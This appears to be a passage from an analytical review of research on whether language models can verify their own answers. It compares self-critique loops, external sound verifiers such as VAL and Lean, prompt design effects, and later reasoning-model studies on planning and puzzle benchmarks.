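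Stechly and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between 70% and 74% to the search algorithm. Tree of Thoughts uses breadth-first search, a classical method that explores all the promising partial solutions at one depth before going deeper. The algorithm keeps track of the combinations, so GPT-4 only has to suggest and rate single steps, which is much easier than writing a whole solution. This explanation is reasonable, although chance is enough to explain a difference of four problems in a hundred. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's position paper from the same period, in which they deny that the method has any "deeper connection to search-based agents".

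A better clue to the value of GPT-4's ratings is an experiment in which Yao and colleagues mixed two models:

| Proposes steps | Rates steps | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |

A better proposer added 43 to 45 points and a better judge added 10 to 12, so most of the success came from better suggestions, as the Arizona State group would predict. Ranking partial solutions is also easier than deciding when to stop, because a search that keeps five candidates can still succeed after a few bad ratings, whereas a loop that ends at the first approval returns a wrong answer if that approval is a false positive.

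### Models that propose and programs that decide

The group recommends not asking the model for the final verdict. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes a plan and outside critics check it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether every move is possible or whether a trip stays within its budget. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models. A controller combines the objections into one feedback prompt, and the process repeats until at least all the hard critics accept the plan.

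If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system outputs is correct by their rules, however bad the model's earlier guesses were. But the system can output a plan only if the model proposes one that passes. With VAL as the critic, Kambhampati and colleagues report that the system solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocks World problems, where the model rarely produced a plausible plan.

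The difficulty is finding sound verifiers, which don't exist for tasks such as essay writing. For a problem like Blocks World, ordinary planning software can find the plan as well as check it, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that this software may need orders of magnitude less computation than their own system. They recommend their system for messier problems that such software can't express, but a complete check is also hardest to write for those problems. Stechly and colleagues expect real applications to rely on many partial critics, whose agreement would count as verification. Such agreement is useful but doesn't guarantee a correct solution, because all the critics may overlook the same fault.

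Language models can help write the critics, and Kambhampati and colleagues had some success with this in travel planning. But somebody then has to check the critics. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) makes the same point about any loop with a self-generated verifier.

Formal mathematics is one current field with both hard problems and a sound verifier. Li and Li explain that a proof accepted by Lean establishes a fixed formal statement, relative to the definitions and axioms in use. A model can therefore make any number of bad attempts without Lean accepting a wrong proof. Passing a finite set of software tests gives no comparable assurance about a program. Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so that has to be judged separately.

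## Whether better prompts and training make self-checking work

Most tasks have no checker like Lean or VAL, so it matters whether GPT-4 failed because language models can't check themselves or because of how the Arizona State group prompted it. In the planning tests, GPT-4 had to give its verdict before any reasoning. The group also tried asking for the reasoning first and reported the results in an appendix to the third paper.

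### Reasoning before the verdict

Stechly and colleagues rewrote the checking prompts to make GPT-4 think step by step before judging an answer. They reran the loop on the same 100 problems per domain and the verifier tests on the same fixed sets of answers. On Game of 24, GPT-4's accuracy as a verifier rose from 87% to 98.8%, and the loop's score rose from 3% to 32%. The other domains changed much less. The last column applies the earlier formula for accepted answers to the new error rates.

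| Domain | Loop, original prompt | Loop, reasoning first | Sound verifier, first error | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Approved answers that should be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 3% | 32% | 38% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 2% | 0% | 37% | 10.7% | 60.2% | 41% |
| Blocks World | 55% | 53% | 87% | 7.6% | 23.9% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 0% | 5% | 8% | 3.2% | 72.8% | 26% |

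On Game of 24, self-critique now did about as well as a sound verifier. Stechly and colleagues stress the remaining six-point gap, but two equally good methods, each run on 100 problems, would differ by that much by chance more than a third of the time. Checking was also no longer the main obstacle, since GPT-4 failed to find a correct expression for 62 of the 100 problems even with a sound verifier.

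It's less clear that the reasoning explains all of the improvement, because the prompts also differ in another way. The original prompt, as printed in the appendix, has GPT-4 check whether an expression "uses only the given numbers" but doesn't list them. The new one lists them and has GPT-4 check that each appears the right number of times. Without the list, a verifier can't reject the earlier example, 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), for leaving out a 1. Most of the fixed test set can be judged without the list, so better arithmetic probably explains most of the rise in accuracy there, but the list may explain much of the jump in the loop's score. The new prompt also made GPT-4 write 17 times as much text, which more than doubled the cost of checking.

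The colouring result is odd. GPT-4 now approved 40% of the correct colourings in the fixed set, up from 4%. It gets about 16 of the 100 graphs right at the first attempt, so if it had approved 40% of those, about six runs would have ended in success at that point. The chance of none doing so would be about 3 in 10,000. GPT-4 must have been much worse at judging its own colourings in the loop than at judging the fixed set, where most of the correct colourings came from the researchers.

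In Blocks World, better verdicts could not have raised the score much. GPT-4 had solved only 60% of the problems with VAL's verdicts alone, so a loop that solved 53% or 55% was already near that limit.

Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 rejected correct plans in Mystery Blocks World only because it had no room to work through them. When they first asked for the explanation before the verdict, GPT-4 still rejected 99 of the 103 correct plans. When they told it to think step by step, it rejected 75, so the lack of room was part of the problem. But GPT-4 still accepted only 27% of correct plans under the misleading names, compared with 76% under the ordinary ones.

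### The Google DeepMind reply

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to overturn the planning result. They used the same kind of loop, in which one model both proposes and judges plans, for up to ten rounds. On 600 Blocks World problems from the Arizona State group's collection, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% on the first attempt and 85.5% with self-critique. With a majority vote of five critiques per plan, it solved 89.3%, compared with 91.5% when VAL checked the plans.

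Their checking prompt contains the rules of the domain and instructs the model to look up the conditions for each move, check whether they hold, and write out the state of the blocks afterwards. In one published run with five blocks, the first plan put block 3 on block 2 at step 6 and then tried to pick up block 2 at step 9. Because the model had written down where block 3 was, it correctly determined that block 2 was covered and rejected the plan. However, its explanation also included the false statement that block 2 was not on the table.

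To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Bohnet and colleagues removed them one after another on 1,000 slightly larger problems, without voting:

| Checking prompt | First plan | After ten rounds | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules of the domain | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
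| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The weakest prompt still included a request for chain of thought, but it produced almost no gain. Gemini needed more specific steps than "think step by step". With the weakest prompt, it seems to have approved wrong plans and stopped. Each round takes two calls, so the number of calls works out to only about 1.7 plans per problem, although nearly half of Gemini's first plans were wrong.

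This is good evidence that the 2023 planning result depended heavily on the prompt, though the experiment differs from the original in several other ways. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model than the GPT-4 of the Arizona State tests. Its planning prompt contained 16 worked examples and gave the problems in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read, while GPT-4's prompt contained one example and used ordinary English. For the headline result, the checking prompt also contained eight worked examples with verdicts the researchers had confirmed using a plan checker. Those eight made no real difference in the other tests (79.7% with them and 79.5% without).

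An appendix helps to separate these differences. Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the Arizona State group's own checking templates and a single worked example. In English, self-critique raised the score only from 18.5% to 19.2% without chain of thought, but from 20.3% to 29.7% with it. In PDDL, the score rose from 40.3% to 47.3% without chain of thought and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it. So with the old English prompt, the newer model gained no more from self-critique than GPT-4 had. The improvement came from the chain-of-thought reasoning, the PDDL notation and the more explicit procedure.

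Bohnet and colleagues don't compare self-critique with fresh guesses that use the same amount of compute, a comparison the Arizona State argument relied mainly on. It's therefore unclear whether Gemini used the content of its critiques or would have done as well by rejecting bad plans and starting again. This doesn't undermine the finding about judgement, because Gemini had no outside verifier while it was revising its plans, so extra attempts could help only if it had some ability to tell good plans from bad ones.

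Their result on a disguised version of Blocks World is also hard to reconcile with the retrieval view. Gemini's score rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with self-critique and voting, compared with 37.3% when VAL checked the plans. If misleading names had made Gemini reject most correct plans, as they did with GPT-4, it could not have matched VAL. The match is weaker evidence that Gemini recognized wrong plans, because approving a wrong plan doesn't lower the score on a problem the model would never have solved anyway, and more than 60% of these problems were like that.

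The gains extended to some other models and tasks. On Blocks World, GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve. Gemini improved from 60.7% to 93.2% on a set of parcel-delivery problems. On the harder of two sets of problems about moving through rooms with locked doors, Gemini rose only from 39.7% to 43.5%, while a sound verifier would have raised its score to 52.3%.

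### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought before answering, mostly by rewarding them on problems whose answers a program can check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, by Jack Lu, Ryan Teehan and colleagues, suggests that such models are not much better at judging their own work. They tested 37 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general knowledge, and had every model reason before giving its verdict.

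Lu and colleagues had models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The benefit of checking, again measured as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, was smallest when models checked themselves, and was negligible in that case for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

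Part of the contrast between families comes from how improvement is measured. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, and a strong model checking other families is often checking weaker solvers with more room to improve. The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same pattern. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers more closely resembled their own.

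Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training raised Qwen3's problem-solving accuracy by 35.4% on average, but it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-checking. One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving, so a second check finds few additional errors that they can recognise. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases can't establish that the models checked their work or that any checking fixed errors.

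If that explanation is right, adding a separate checking loop like those of 2023 helps a reasoning model as little as it helped GPT-4, but for a different reason. GPT-4 gained little because it judged solutions badly, while a reasoning model may gain little because its first answer already includes the benefit of checking.

One result in the study supports the old complexity argument. Checking helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (a standard logic problem) than on factual questions. Sudoku and 3SAT solutions can be checked with a short procedure, while judging a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. There would be no particular reason to expect this pattern if the length of the correct procedure made no difference to language models.

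In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors in text and tested 14 open models without reasoning training. The models failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct identical errors from an outside source. This probably doesn't explain GPT-4's failure, because the Arizona State loop sent each answer back in a separate query, where it would have looked much like an answer from an outside source.

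Developers can also train models to check their own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports gains from this training. The work started from the finding that training a model to solve mathematics problems better doesn't bring a matching improvement in how well it verifies its own solutions. Together with the Qwen comparison, this finding makes it unlikely that better problem-solving alone produces good self-checking.

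### Asking for more verdicts

Voting among five critiques gave Gemini about five extra points on the larger Blocks World problems. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much repeated judging can help, using two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, code and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers to a problem and scored each answer repeatedly, and the answer with the highest average score became the final one.

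Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. Even with the best scoring method, it stopped an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers was right. To explain this, Buvanesh and colleagues take a wrong and a right answer to the same problem and let q be the probability that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. This probability splits into two parts:

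$$q = q^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the ordering changes between rounds of scoring. If q is 0.5, each term is 0.25 and the model's ordering is no better than chance. Averaging more scores makes the ordering more consistent and pushes q towards 0 or 1. This helps if the model tends to favour the right answer, but if it favours the wrong one, q approaches 1 and the model becomes consistently wrong, even as the variance disappears. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough computation, these consistent errors would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

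How the answers are presented to the model also matters. The best method shuffled them into random groups of four and had the model score each group together, which beat the strongest earlier method by up to seven points on mathematics and puzzles. Comparing answers seems to help a model find errors in them. The Arizona State group had GPT-4 judge one answer at a time, so its figures may understate how well GPT-4 could have chosen among several.

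These models are small, and the strongest models may be less biased. But a good judge could still improve strong models' results by picking the best of several attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 13.0 points higher when success on any of five attempts counted than when only one attempt did, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.9 points higher. Those figures assume perfect selection and don't measure how well either model would choose among its own attempts.

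### The Arizona State group since o1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, led the group to revise part of its account. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that the preview version solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocks World problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. They had previously described language models as approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner", apparently a different kind of system.

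However, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. The researchers then made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. Checking any of those 54 plans move by move would show that it breaks a rule or misses the goal, so o1-preview was evidently not checking its finished plans reliably. This evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the model to judge its plans.

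The Arizona State researchers continued to recommend pairing language models with a sound verifier. Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1's scores improved further when they put it in a loop with one, as in LLM-Modulo. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) still calls the use of language models as verifiers "known to be problematic". The evidence it cites is the group's own study of GPT-4, which can't establish whether the same is true of reasoning models, because they are trained so differently.

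The Arizona State researchers attribute the progress to training, in which a verifier program checks the model's answers and developers reward the correct ones. In their account, the model gradually absorbs the verifier's signal into its guesses. They call this "compiling reasoning into retrieval" and regard it as the design they recommend, applied during training instead of when the model answers. This fairly describes where much of the improvement came from, but it makes the retrieval view harder to test, because almost any new ability could count as compiled. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have gone beyond approximate retrieval.

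The group has also warned against reading a model's written reasoning as a record of real checking. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, describes models trained to solve mazes from examples that included the steps of a search algorithm. Models trained with steps from the wrong maze found correct paths about as often as models trained with the right steps, and sometimes more often. If that carries over to large models, Lu's count of "wait" and "let me check" is a poor measure of how much checking a model does.

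This finding may not carry over very far. These models learned a narrow task from a fixed format, whereas the share of planning problems that Gemini solved with self-critique fell from 79.5% to 57.5% as Bohnet and colleagues removed the instructions for what to write down. At least in that case, writing out a proper check mattered a great deal. The group's point about trust is better supported, because a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer. The group wants users or independent programs to verify the solution itself, and some of its members are now applying outside checks earlier. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers to steer a reasoning model while it is still working towards an answer.
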